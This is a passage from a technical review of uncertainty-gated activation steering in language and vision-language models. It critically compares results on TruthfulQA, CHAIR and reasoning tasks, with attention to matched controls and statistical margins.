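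The thesis used this idea under less favourable conditions. Vazhentsev and colleagues took the score from the middle third of the layers (10 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B), while Obule took it from layers 26 and 29, where the gate acts. For chat models like those in the thesis, Vazhentsev and colleagues set w to 0.9, so attention contributes little to the score. They designed RAUQ to rank whole answers by averaging over tokens, so its success at that task is weak evidence for using it one token at a time.

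### Three rules for setting the strength

Let uₜ be the uncertainty at token t and g(uₜ) its value after rescaling. Obule tried three ways of combining it with the base strength α:

- Multiplicative: αₜ = α · g(uₜ)
- Additive: αₜ = α + g(uₜ)
- Maximum: αₜ = max(α, g(uₜ))

Each rule clips the result to between 0 and 2α, so the gate can at most double the base strength and can never reverse the direction. The multiplicative rule also applies mean-preserving normalisation, which divides every αₜ by the answer's average and multiplies it by α. This provides a built-in matched control, because the average strength then equals α and the gate only moves steering from high-confidence tokens to low-confidence ones.

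One wrong answer in TruthfulQA is that a monkey raised by humans "will learn human language". The table applies the multiplicative rule to this answer with α = 0.15, the main setting in the thesis. The entropies are invented for illustration.

| Token | Rescaled entropy g | α · g | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.06 | 0.0090 | 0.18 |
| will | 0.02 | 0.0030 | 0.06 |
| learn | 0.04 | 0.0060 | 0.12 |
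| human | 0.12 | 0.0180 | 0.36 |
| language | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.15 |

As intended, the gate steers hardest at "human", where the answer goes wrong, and barely at all at "language", which follows easily from it. But the strength at "human" is above the cap of 0.30, and clipping it again would lower the average to 0.138. The thesis requires both the cap and the preserved average, but gives no rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

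With the same entropies, the additive rule gives strengths from 0.16 to 0.27. The maximum rule gives 0.15 at every token, the same as fixed-strength steering, because no entropy exceeds α.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions has about five answer options, only one of them right. Obule adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice, so the model does not write an answer. The second benchmark, CREAK, has 1,371 factual claims that the model must judge true or false.

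The thesis tested nine gates on each model, one for every combination of signal and rule. The last column gives the number of questions the model answered correctly with the best gate minus the number with fixed strength, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test and model | Unsteered | Fixed strength | Nine gates, worst to best | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.313 | 0.430 | 0.401–0.410 | −16 |
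| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-13B | 0.355 | 0.496 | 0.472–0.480 | −13 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B | 0.504 | 0.546 | 0.543–0.552 | +5 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen1.5-7B | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.274–0.278 | −11 |
| CREAK, Llama-2-7B | 0.791 | 0.865 | 0.858–0.862 | −4 |
| CREAK, Llama-2-13B | 0.647 | 0.754 | 0.748–0.752 | −3 |
| CREAK, Mistral-7B | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896–0.897 | +4 |
| CREAK, Qwen1.5-7B | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.861–0.866 | 0 |

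Steering at fixed strength improved every model on both tests, by as much as 14 percentage points. The gated runs kept most of that improvement (75% to 83% of it for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA). This is unsurprising, since most of the steered layers worked just as they did in the fixed-strength runs.

The differences between gated and fixed-strength steering are much smaller. Judging them requires knowing how many questions the two methods disagreed on, but the thesis gives only the totals. If the methods were equally good and disagreed on n questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √n. The 5-question lead with Mistral would be at least twice that gap only if the methods disagreed on six or fewer questions, and a 16-question deficit only if they disagreed on 64 or fewer.

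On TruthfulQA, all 27 gated runs on the two Llama models and Qwen scored below fixed strength. These runs are far from independent, because they all use the same questions and the nine runs on each model share the same ungated layers, but their agreement makes it unlikely that one unlucky choice of signal or rule caused the losses. The evidence for a gain on Mistral is weaker. The best of its nine gates, chosen after the fact, beat fixed strength by five questions, and the average gate was ahead by only two. On CREAK, all nine gates beat fixed strength with Mistral, by three or four questions out of 1,371.

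In a 2025 post titled *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, TruthfulQA's creators warned that a model shown all the options together can score well by picking the odd one out. They now recommend a version with two options per question, though they consider past results probably valid. Obule scored each option separately, so this shortcut was not available.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that even in the new version, a simple classifier with six surface features could tell true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Many of the questions invite a misconception, so the right answer is often a denial. Some of the gain from steering towards truthfulness could therefore come from a preference for denials, and a gate that weakened this preference would lower the model's score without making it less accurate about the world.

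### Free-form answers

Obule also had three of the models write answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions, and a language model judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. For Llama-2-7B, 90% of the answers were truthful with fixed-strength steering and 83% with either the entropy gate or the attention gate. The gates raised the share of informative answers from 90% to 98%. Obule found the gated answers longer, less focused and more speculative, so they were probably judged more informative because they contained more. With Mistral, the gates lowered the share of truthful answers from 94% to 92% and made the answers less informative.

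The Qwen results show why a truthfulness score is not enough on its own. Fixed-strength steering scored 95% and the entropy gate 96%, but only 3% and 9% of their answers, respectively, were informative. Much of the text was incoherent, and such text rarely contains a false claim.

It is hard to tell from this test whether steering helped at all. All three models have the same unsteered scores, 94% truthful and 88% informative. Obule took these scores from one fixed set of answers, which the models apparently shared. If that set came from Llama-2-7B, even fixed-strength steering made that model's answers slightly less truthful.

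Obule argues that the gate failed because uncertainty is widespread in free text and persists from one token to the next, so the gate keeps disturbing the output. This can't be true of long outputs in general, since entropy gates have reduced errors in image descriptions. The thesis's gate may instead have failed because its signals were poor or because of the way it set the strength.

### Signals close to chance

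To find out why the gates did poorly, Obule checked whether the signals were higher on wrong answers than on right ones. For 100 TruthfulQA questions, the thesis counts every token of a wrong option as wrong and every token of the right option as right, then measures how well each signal separates the two groups in Llama-2-7B:

| Signal | AUC at layer 26 | AUC at layer 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.517 | 0.515 |
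| Attention-based score | 0.511 | 0.512 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.500 | not recorded |

Guessing would give 0.5. A gate that relies on such signals applies its extra steering about equally to right and wrong answers. Obule ran this check on only one model, so the check can't explain why Mistral did slightly better.

However, the signals may be better than these labels make them look. The right answer to the monkey question, "It will learn to interact with humans", starts with the same three words as the wrong answer. Because both answers follow the same question, every signal computed token by token has the same values on those words. But the analysis counts them as right in one answer and wrong in the other. Shared words like these pull the AUC towards 0.5 however good the signal is.

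Tokens that come after the error have a similar effect. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined false passages that people had marked in the output of four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. Entropy detected the first token of a false passage with an AUC of almost 0.8, but it detected later tokens only slightly better than chance. Once a model has begun a wrong name or date, it can complete the passage with confidence. If a false passage has seven tokens, with an AUC of 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the other six, the overall AUC is only 0.54.

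Entropy could therefore still be a useful signal at the one token where an answer goes wrong, despite the near-chance AUC in the thesis. Obule did find that wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones, though the two distributions overlapped heavily. But even if entropy were a good signal at the decisive token, the gate would also react to entropy at every other token, and would apply much of its extra steering to harmless choices of wording.

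There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble on questions like these. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how well a score S can separate right answers from wrong ones:

|AUC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

Here p is the share of right answers and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. If half the answers are right and I is 0.005, the AUC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They then show that entropy can carry almost no information about correctness. In their example, a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer that differ only at one key point and otherwise continue in a routine way. The entropy is then practically the same for both answers, and the AUC can be arbitrarily close to 0.5. Many pairs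 of options in TruthfulQA are close to this case.

Entropy does help tell right answers from wrong ones on some factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Srey and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.83 for Ministral-3-8B and 0.73 for Gemma-2-9B. These figures are for whole answers the models wrote themselves, an easier test than labelling single tokens. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the AUC for Qwen-3-4B was 0.34, so the model tended to be more certain when it was wrong, and a gate would have steered its right answers hardest.

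TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for a confidence gate because it targets misconceptions, and a model may be confident when it repeats one. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on a model's activations separated right from wrong answers far better than output uncertainty did on TruthfulQA, but no better on standard questions. The thesis is therefore better evidence about gating on misconceptions than about gating on facts that a model has only partly learned.

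### Losses that the signals do not explain

Poor signals probably explain only part of the gate's losses. Under the multiplicative rule, a signal that ranks tokens at random should spread the same average amount of steering less evenly than a fixed strength does. Obule argues that this variation adds noise and that the gate weakens useful steering, but two of the results don't fit this account.

One comes from the Mahalanobis gate, whose signal is the same for every token in an answer. Mean-preserving normalisation should cancel that signal and leave a strength of exactly α at every token, so the multiplicative version should have matched the fixed-strength score of 0.430 on Llama-2-7B. It scored 0.401, which is 24 fewer right answers and the worst result of the nine.

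An optional step in the thesis's procedure could be responsible. This step subtracts the answer's average uncertainty from each token's before the strength is set. With a constant signal, the result is zero at every token, which would switch off steering in the last two layers. If that happened, 0.401 is the score for steering six layers instead of eight, and the multiplicative entropy gate, at 0.405, got only about three more answers right. A run with steering in only the first six layers would settle this, but the thesis doesn't include one.

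The maximum rule never sets a strength below α, so it can't weaken the steering. Yet on Llama-2-7B it scored 0.409 or 0.410 with each of the three signals, about 2 points below fixed strength. Either extra steering in the last two layers lowers the score, or the code did something other than what the thesis describes.

### The exception at a higher base strength

Obule repeated the TruthfulQA test on Llama-2-7B with α raised from 0.15 to 0.4. This time every signal beat fixed strength:

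| Method | α = 0.15 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 0.430 | 0.455 |
| Entropy gate | 0.405 | 0.464 |
| Mahalanobis gate | 0.401 | 0.457 |
| Attention gate | 0.408 | 0.458 |

(The gated figures for 0.15 are for the multiplicative rule. The thesis labels the gates at 0.4 in the same way, so they probably use it too.)

According to Obule, noise in the signal dominates when the base strength is weak, while a strong base strength makes the steering effective and lets the gate selectively amplify it at the last moment. This is hard to reconcile with the near-chance AUC, since raising α doesn't make the signal better at finding wrong answers.

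It also conflicts with the thesis's own measurements. Obule recorded the strengths the gate applied in layers 26 and 29 and found nearly the same distribution at both values of α. At α = 0.15, their average was similar to or below the fixed strength. So raising α to 0.4 left the steering in the gated layers roughly unchanged and increased it only in the six ungated layers.

The fixed-strength run used a strength of 0.4 in all eight layers, while the gated run used 0.4 in six layers and probably not much more than 0.15 in the last two. On average, the gate therefore weakened steering in those two layers rather than amplifying it.

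The entropy gate's rise from 0.405 to 0.464, about 48 questions, must therefore come almost entirely from the ungated layers. Fixed-strength steering gained only about 20 questions when the strength was raised in all eight layers together. Probably 0.4 is a good strength for the earlier layers and too high for the last two, where the direction is longest. If so, any method that kept the last two layers weaker might have done as well, including a constant strength that ignored the model's confidence. Obule did not run the matched control, which would use 0.4 in the first six layers and the gate's average strength in the last two.

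The thesis's record of the applied strengths conflicts with its description of the rule, because mean-preserving normalisation should have raised the average strength in the gated layers to 0.4. If the record is wrong, the argument about the ungated layers and Obule's explanation of the losses at 0.15 both fail, since both rely on it.

The exception is small. At strength 0.4, the entropy gate leads fixed strength by 7 questions out of 817, and the other two gates lead by about 2 each. The 7-question lead would exceed twice the typical chance gap only if the entropy gate and fixed strength disagreed on no more than 12 questions. The thesis has no results at this strength for the other three models.

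Raising the baseline's fixed strength to 0.4 added about 20 correct answers, nearly three times the entropy gate's lead, although Obule's search over strengths put the peak at 0.15. *Representation Engineering* had earlier reported 47.9% for Llama-2-7B and 54.0% for Llama-2-13B with contrast vectors, also higher than any gated score in the thesis for those models. The unsteered accuracies in the two studies differ by less than half a point, so the tests seem comparable.

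## Describing images without inventing objects

In Obule's experiments, gating the steering of each token by uncertainty made free-form answers less truthful. Published results are better for image description, where a common error is to mention an object that isn't in the picture. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, described a busy street crossing and said that one of the pedestrians had a frisbee, though the picture didn't show one. Vision-language models convert an image into token-like vectors and pass them to a language model, which may add objects that usually appear in such scenes.

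Two methods from 2026 use a model's confidence to keep it from inventing objects. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* presents EGDR, a hard gate that steers either at a fixed strength or not at all, and is more likely to steer when entropy is high, meaning the model is less confident. *Steer Where It Matters* presents token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS), a soft gate that changes the strength at each token and caps it when the model is confident.

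### A threshold that falls with uncertainty

EGDR steers towards a direction that represents what the model gets from the image. To find it, one takes yes-or-no questions about objects that the model answered correctly, replays each answer with the image masked, and averages the differences in activations. Part of this difference comes from the model's habit of guessing from language alone. A second direction, u, captures that habit by subtracting right answers from wrong ones, all with the image masked. EGDR removes the overlap between the two:

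v = v_raw − (v_raw · u) u

It then rescales v to length 1. At each token, the risk score measures how far the current activations h point away from v:

R = −cos(h, v)

The gate adds 1.1 times v to the residual stream whenever R exceeds a threshold τ. It does this only at the second-to-last layer, which gave the best accuracy on held-out questions. Steering at the last layer instead cut the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 88.6 to 72.4.

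The threshold comes from the model's own correct answers. EGDR computes R for each of them and sets τ at the 80th percentile, so that the gate would open on about a fifth of correct answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, τ is −0.094. In other words, the gate opens when the cosine between h and v is below 0.094. (The paper attributes the negative value to activations that point slightly away from v, but by its own definition a negative risk means that they point slightly towards it.)

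A static gate would use this τ at every token. EGDR lowers it according to the normalised entropy Ĥ, on the same scale of 0 to 1 that Obule used. When the model answers the calibration questions, the middle 80% of its entropies lie between 0.008 and 0.059. EGDR rescales entropy to this band and cuts off anything outside it:

ê = (Ĥ − 0.008) / (0.059 − 0.008), limited to between 0 and 1

τ_eff = τ − w · ê · |τ|

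The weight w is 0.5. At an entropy of 0.030, ê is 0.022/0.051, or about 0.43, and the threshold is −0.094 − 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.094, or about −0.114.

A more familiar way to lower the threshold τ is to multiply it by (1 − wê), but this raises τ towards zero when τ is negative. The table compares the two formulas. For scale, its second column shows a choice between two tokens with about the same entropy, given LLaVA's vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens.

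| Normalised entropy | Similar two-token choice | ê | EGDR threshold | τ(1 − wê) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 or less | 98% against 2% | 0 | −0.094 | −0.094 |
| 0.030 | 90% against 10% | 0.43 | −0.114 | −0.074 |
| 0.059 or more | 70% against 30% | 1 | −0.141 | −0.047 |

Suppose the risk at some token is −0.10 and the entropy is 0.030. A static gate stays closed because the risk is below its threshold of −0.094. EGDR opens because its threshold at that entropy is −0.114. With the familiar formula, the gate would stay closed even at a riskier −0.08, where the static gate would open, so it would steer less when the model was unsure.

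The band is narrow because it comes from short, confident answers. In captions, 71.6% of tokens have an entropy above 0.059, so EGDR mostly switches between two thresholds, −0.094 and −0.141, and rarely uses the values in between.

The gate also uses entropy from the previous step. If the model is uncertain when it generates "frisbee", the threshold falls only after the word is in the caption. The gate can then affect later words but can't remove that one. This is a handicap if, as Snel and Oh found for text, entropy is most informative at the first token of a false passage. It matters less if uncertain tokens are usually consecutive.

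### Separating timing from amount

The main test is CHAIR, a benchmark that compares the objects in a caption with human labels for the image. It measures the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of object mentions that are invented. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over ten samples of 500 images each. VTI is an earlier method that steers every layer at every token.

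| Method | Firing rate | Captions with an invented object | Invented mentions | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 53.0% | 15.3% | 96.1 |
| VTI | 100% | 36.0% | 15.6% | 78.3 |
| Static gate | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% | 88.4 |
| Static gate, matched firing rate | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% | not given |
| EGDR | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% | 87.6 |

The static gate accounts for 21 of the 24 points by which EGDR improves on the unsteered model. Earlier work gives this part of the result some support. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same static gate, with the same risk score and a percentile threshold. On the same model, it cut the share of captions with an invented object from 54% to 30%.

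Wu and colleagues also tried removing the threshold, which leaves fixed-strength steering. LLaVA-1.5 then repeated itself endlessly. For LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family, 34% of captions contained an invented object without the threshold, 26% with it, and 30% with no steering. Qwen2.5-VL did equally well with and without the threshold. Some models therefore need a gate far more than others, at least at the strengths the researchers chose.

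EGDR's share of captions with an invented object is 3 points lower than the static gate's, but EGDR also steers more tokens, 58% compared with 21%. The matched control removes this difference by lowering the static gate's constant threshold from the 80th to the 45th percentile of risk. The static gate then steers 58.2% of tokens, and its share of captions with an invented object falls to 30.5%. Half of EGDR's lead therefore comes from steering more tokens. The other 1.5 points, or seven to eight captions in 500, come from using entropy to change which tokens are steered.

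This control is fairly demanding because it steers the 58% of tokens with the highest risk, rather than a random selection. EGDR can beat it only if results improve when it skips some high-risk tokens where the model is confident and steers lower-risk ones where the model is uncertain.

Other settings gave similar results. With w at 0.25, EGDR fired on 38% of tokens and matched the control's 30.5%. With w at 1.0, it fired on 71% and got 29.5%. The best result, 28.5%, came from taking the entropy band from captions instead of short answers, which made EGDR fire on 52% of tokens. This version uses more of the range between the two thresholds, so degrees of uncertainty may carry some information that the main version discards.

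### Shorter captions and longer outputs

A model can invent fewer objects by mentioning fewer objects overall. EGDR's captions are 9% shorter than the unsteered ones but almost as long as the static gate's, so length in words can't explain much of the difference between the two gates.

The results for the total effect of steering are less reassuring. The share of captions with an invented object fell by 45%, but the share of object mentions that are invented fell by only 11%. If each affected caption still contained as many invented objects as before, the model must have mentioned about 38% fewer objects. Or the remaining invented objects may be concentrated in fewer captions. The paper reports neither the number of objects mentioned nor how many of the real objects the captions include, so we can't tell how much useful description was lost.

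EGDR's lead over the static gate grows with the caption length limit, from 0.5 points at 64 tokens to 1.5 at 128 and 3 at 512. The paper presents this as support for the mechanism, because a gate that depends on earlier entropies has more chances to act in a longer text. However, longer captions also give every method more invented objects to remove. Without steering, the share of LLaVA-NeXT captions with an invented object rises from 11% at 64 tokens to 30% at 512, so the lead in percentage points would grow even if EGDR's proportional advantage stayed constant.

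Entropy cannot affect one-word answers. There is no previous token when the model chooses its first one, so EGDR sets ê to 0 and uses the static threshold. The results on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, are consistent with this, since EGDR's F1 scores are within 0.02 points of the static gate's. They confirm that EGDR does no harm on these questions, but are not evidence that it helps.

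EGDR increases the time to generate a token by about 2%, from 14.29 milliseconds without steering to 14.60. The static gate takes just as long, so almost all of the extra time comes from the risk score and the steering.

### How firm is the margin?

The EGDR paper gives no confidence intervals and acknowledges that it is still unknown how stable the method's lead over the matched control is. On a single sample of 500 images, a lead of seven or eight captions could easily be chance. Across ten samples, the lead is about 75 captions in 5,000. If the samples hardly overlap and the two gates disagreed on fewer than about 1,400 captions, which is plausible, that lead would be more than twice the gap that chance typically produces.

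But the published figures are less precise than that calculation assumes. Every caption-level rate is a multiple of 0.5%, although an average over 5,000 captions could vary in steps of 0.02 points. If the rates were rounded to the nearest half point, the true margin could be anywhere from 1 to 2 points.

The comparison figures have a more serious problem. The EGDR paper lists POPE results for five other methods on LLaVA-1.5, and all 45 scores are exactly 0.02 points higher than those Wu and colleagues published nine months earlier for the same methods and model. For LLaVA-NeXT, the 512-token caption results for the unsteered model, VTI and the static gate match those in *REVIS* to two decimal places.

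According to the EGDR paper, every method ran in the same pipeline on newly sampled questions and images. Independent runs would almost never agree this closely, and the paper doesn't explain the agreement or cite *REVIS*. Its LLaVA-NeXT result, in which EGDR lowers the static gate's 26.0% to 24.5%, therefore adds little evidence, especially without a matched control. The caption results for LLaVA-1.5 differ from the earlier ones, so the central comparison may be sound, but it is weak evidence until someone reproduces it with the published code.

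### The coin flip as a control

The simplest matched control for a token-level gate is a gate that ignores the text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested such a gate on its own. At each token it steers at full strength with probability p and otherwise does nothing. They used it to make text less toxic or to add fear or sadness to neutral text. Their steering direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

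The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Toxicity and fear are probabilities assigned by separate classifiers.

| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about half of the tokens at random gives 90% of the toxicity reduction that steering 87% of them gives. A confidence gate that skipped half the tokens and kept 90% of the effect would therefore do no better than chance. For fear, the random gate keeps only 43% of the effect at the same firing rate. A random gate has to be tested on each task because its effect can't be inferred from the firing rate.

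Steering fewer tokens at random also made the text more fluent and less repetitive. A confidence gate should therefore outperform random selection on fluency too before we attribute any improvement to the confidence signal.

Differences in strength also complicate the comparison. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as the firing rate falls, since fewer interventions must produce the same overall effect. Gates with different firing rates should therefore be tuned separately. EGDR and the plain static gate both use a strength of 1.1, although EGDR fires on 58% of tokens and the static gate on 21%, so a stronger static gate might close some of the 3-point gap. The comparison at 58% largely avoids this problem.

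Much of the same team then put entropy gates up against the coin flip. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, gave every gate the same direction, layer and strength, so that only the choice of tokens differed. Their procedure is a good model for matched controls:

- They tuned each gate's threshold on separate examples until it reached the target firing rate.
- They did this with steering switched on, because steering changes the activations that some gates read at later tokens.
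- They measured the firing rates again on the test prompts, where they stayed within 4 percentage points of the target.

One entropy gate steered tokens after high entropy, and another steered them after a rise in entropy. Two other gates depended on how well the activations already matched the target behaviour, not on confidence. The simpler one steered the tokens that matched least, and the other also used roughly the last five tokens.

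At the lowest firing rates, the two alignment gates changed behaviour two to three times as much as the entropy gates or the coin flip did. This held for both models and all three targets. The differences shrank as the firing rate rose, because at high rates every gate steers nearly every token.

The high-entropy gate preserved fluency slightly better than the coin flip. When the gates steered half the tokens in answers to ordinary instructions, perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text looks to a language model) was 28.1 with the high-entropy gate, 30.2 with the coin flip and 24.5 with the simpler alignment gate, compared with 23.0 without steering. The gap between the high-entropy gate and the coin flip is smaller than the variation in either figure, so even this advantage is uncertain.

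These results help explain why entropy adds so little in EGDR. EGDR's risk score is an alignment signal, because it measures how closely the activations match the direction that represents the image. The static gate therefore already uses the kind of signal that worked best for Eshraghi and colleagues, and entropy only adjusts the gate's threshold. The two studies have different targets, though, and neither of the coin-flip papers tested for invented objects.

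### Where entropy does beat chance

The entropy gates in that comparison were adapted from *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where entropy had worked well. That method changes the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. A second model estimates the value V of each possible next token, which is how good the finished answer is likely to be if that token is chosen, and the method multiplies the token's probability by exp(βV). The paper then compares gates that apply this correction to only some tokens.

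In tests with two small models on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, the entropy gate beat random selection at almost every firing rate. It also beat gates based on attention or on a token's position in the answer. Correcting between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results, and correcting all of them was sometimes worse.

The kind of intervention probably explains much of the difference. Changing the output probabilities affects later text only if it changes which token the model picks. It rarely does when the model is confident, so a random gate wastes many of its corrections there. Activation steering at a middle layer may influence later text even when the model is confident, because later tokens can attend to the altered activations even if the current token stays the same.

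EGDR falls between these cases. It changes activations, but so close to the output that only one later layer can pass the change on to other tokens. Most of its effect should be on the next word, so entropy may be more useful to EGDR than it was in Eshraghi and colleagues' tests at layer 16.

The value model also evaluates the options anew at each step, whereas a steering direction always pushes the same way. Locating the model's uncertainty is more useful if the correction can favor the better option. However, Hu and colleagues warn that high entropy doesn't always mark an important decision, and that some tokens predicted with confidence have large effects on what follows.

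### Capping the strength instead

TLVS gives confidence a smaller role. Its main signal is how much the image matters to the next token. At each step the model makes one prediction with the image (p) and one without it (q), and TLVS measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

VS = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero if the image makes no difference. For most tokens in a caption it makes very little, because words such as "of" and "the" follow from the text alone. TLVS subtracts the calibration average, 0.091, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.293. It then turns the result z into a strength with a sigmoid:

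λ = 1.5 / (1 + exp(−(z − 2.25)))

At a token with average sensitivity, z is 0 and the strength is about 0.14. When VS is 0.75, the strength is 0.75, half the maximum, and when VS is 1.5, it is 1.39. This soft gate leaves most tokens almost untouched, so in practice it also controls when steering happens.

The confidence cap comes afterwards. In the entropy version, TLVS standardises the entropy of the prediction made with the image, using the mean and standard deviation from calibration, and passes it through a second sigmoid:

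H̄ = (H − μ_H) / σ_H

λ_cap = 1.5 / (1 + exp(−(H̄ − b) / s))

The final strength is the smaller of λ and λ_cap. The constants b and s set the midpoint and steepness of the cap. The paper doesn't give their values, but with b = 0 and s = 1, for example, an entropy one standard deviation above average gives a cap of 1.10, and one standard deviation below gives 0.40. If the image signal sets λ to 1.39, the token gets a strength of 1.10 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. If it sets λ to only 0.14, neither cap has any effect. Uncertainty can therefore never raise the strength above the value set by the image signal.

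The standard settings use an optional cap based on the margin between the top two tokens, not the entropy version. The cap's upper limit of 2.0 is above the maximum steering strength of 1.5, so it can affect only tokens where the model is confident enough to bring the cap below 1.5.

The overall results are good. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, TLVS lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 46.0% to 31.2%. It also raised the share of real objects that the captions mention from 78.9% to 82.2%, so the model didn't improve merely by saying less. (The unsteered 46.0% differs from the 53.0% in the EGDR experiments, which used other images and settings, so the two methods' scores can't be compared directly.)

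An ablation on AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, leaves out parts of the method to separate the effect of the steering direction from that of the varying strength. The refined direction comes from further training on captions that people had corrected.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: descriptions with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5: objects covered | Qwen2.5-VL: descriptions with a hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL: objects covered |
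|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| First direction, fixed strength | 35.9% | 45.4% | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Refined direction, fixed strength | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Refined direction, varying strength | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Varying the strength reduced hallucinations in both models and recovered most or all of the lost coverage. A weaker fixed strength might also have recovered coverage, but it would normally leave more hallucinations, so the signal probably helps. No run used a fixed strength equal to TLVS's average, which would be the matched control.

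None of the runs isolates the effect of the confidence limit. The last row adds the limit and the image signal together, so the improvement could come entirely from the image signal. The image signal also makes TLVS slow, because it requires a second prediction without the image, which raises the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

In the paper's measurements, TLVS steered invented objects more strongly on average than real ones, and both more strongly than other words. The cap may have weakened this pattern, because it protects confident tokens and some invented objects are confident errors. The image signal could also miss inventions that come from language habits, since the model would predict them with or without the image.

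## Steering a chain of reasoning at its undecided points

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a single word can determine the answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found that steering changes the answer most easily while the model could still reach different answers, and hardly at all once it has settled on one. This only partly supports steering at uncertain points, because an answer that is easy to change may already be right.

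### Measuring how open the answer is

The paper's main example is a word problem. A book sold for 27.50 brings a 10% profit, and the question is what profit or loss it would bring at 25.75. Llama-3.2 3B Instruct correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, which makes the right answer a 3% profit. But it then set out to calculate "the loss" and answered a 3% loss.

To find out where the answer was decided, Zur and colleagues used a method called forking paths analysis:

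1. The model writes one answer, the base path, and the researchers record the likeliest alternatives at every token.
2. They cut the path at token t, insert each alternative in turn and let the model finish the answer several times.
3. They average the final answers, weighting each alternative by its probability.

The result is the outcome distribution at token t. Suppose the next word is "profit" with probability 0.4 and "loss" with probability 0.6. If 90% of the continuations after "profit" reach the right answer and 5% of those after "loss" do, the right answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. Predictive entropy can be high even when the outcome is settled, for example when the next-word probability is split between "so" and "therefore".

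Zur and colleagues computed the steering direction as the difference in mean activations between 500 generations that ended in a chosen target answer and 500 that didn't. They sampled ten continuations, adding this direction at token t and every later token. Steering success is the share of continuations that reached the target minus the share that would have reached it without steering. If seven of ten continuations reach an answer that had a probability of 0.39 without steering, success is 0.31.

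In the book problem, steering towards the right answer worked fairly well up to token 114, the word "loss". At that token, the outcome distribution shifted sharply towards the wrong answer, and steering success fell almost to zero. Across the tokens of this path, steering success correlated with the target's original probability at 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues took the questions from tests of school mathematics, algebra and graduate-level science, choosing ones where the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten attempts.

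### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation is with the probability of the target answer, which is not the same as uncertainty. A model that gives the target a 95% chance is as certain as one that gives it 5%. If steering adds a constant to the target's log-odds, adding 1 raises a 1% probability to 2.7% and a 30% probability to 54%. Success would then rise with the original probability even if commitment had no special effect. Tokens on the same path are also far from independent, so a path where the probability changes sharply once provides little more than two observations, one from before the change and one from after.

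Steering can sometimes change a settled answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions about sport, history, logic and social behaviour. On most tasks, a probe could predict the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88 and models gained most from writing out their reasoning.

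Yet adding the probe's direction throughout the reasoning often flipped the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same length. Cox and colleagues tried strengths up to 20 times the length of their direction, whereas Zur and colleagues added theirs at its natural length. Cox and colleagues also started steering before the model had written any reasoning, while the model in the book problem had already written "loss". Commitment may therefore depend on the strength of the steering and on what the model has already written. In a follow-up test on a model trained for reasoning, few answers flipped in either direction.

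An answer that is easy to change isn't necessarily worth changing. Cox and colleagues applied steering only on questions that the models had answered correctly, so every flip replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The models often wrote an argument to support the wrong answer. One argument contained the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and others had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

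Zur and colleagues avoided this problem by building a separate direction for each question from generations that reached a known answer. In practice the answer isn't known in advance, so a method needs a direction that tends to help whichever answer is correct. It also needs a measure of uncertainty that takes less compute, since forking paths analysis uses millions of tokens for a single base path.

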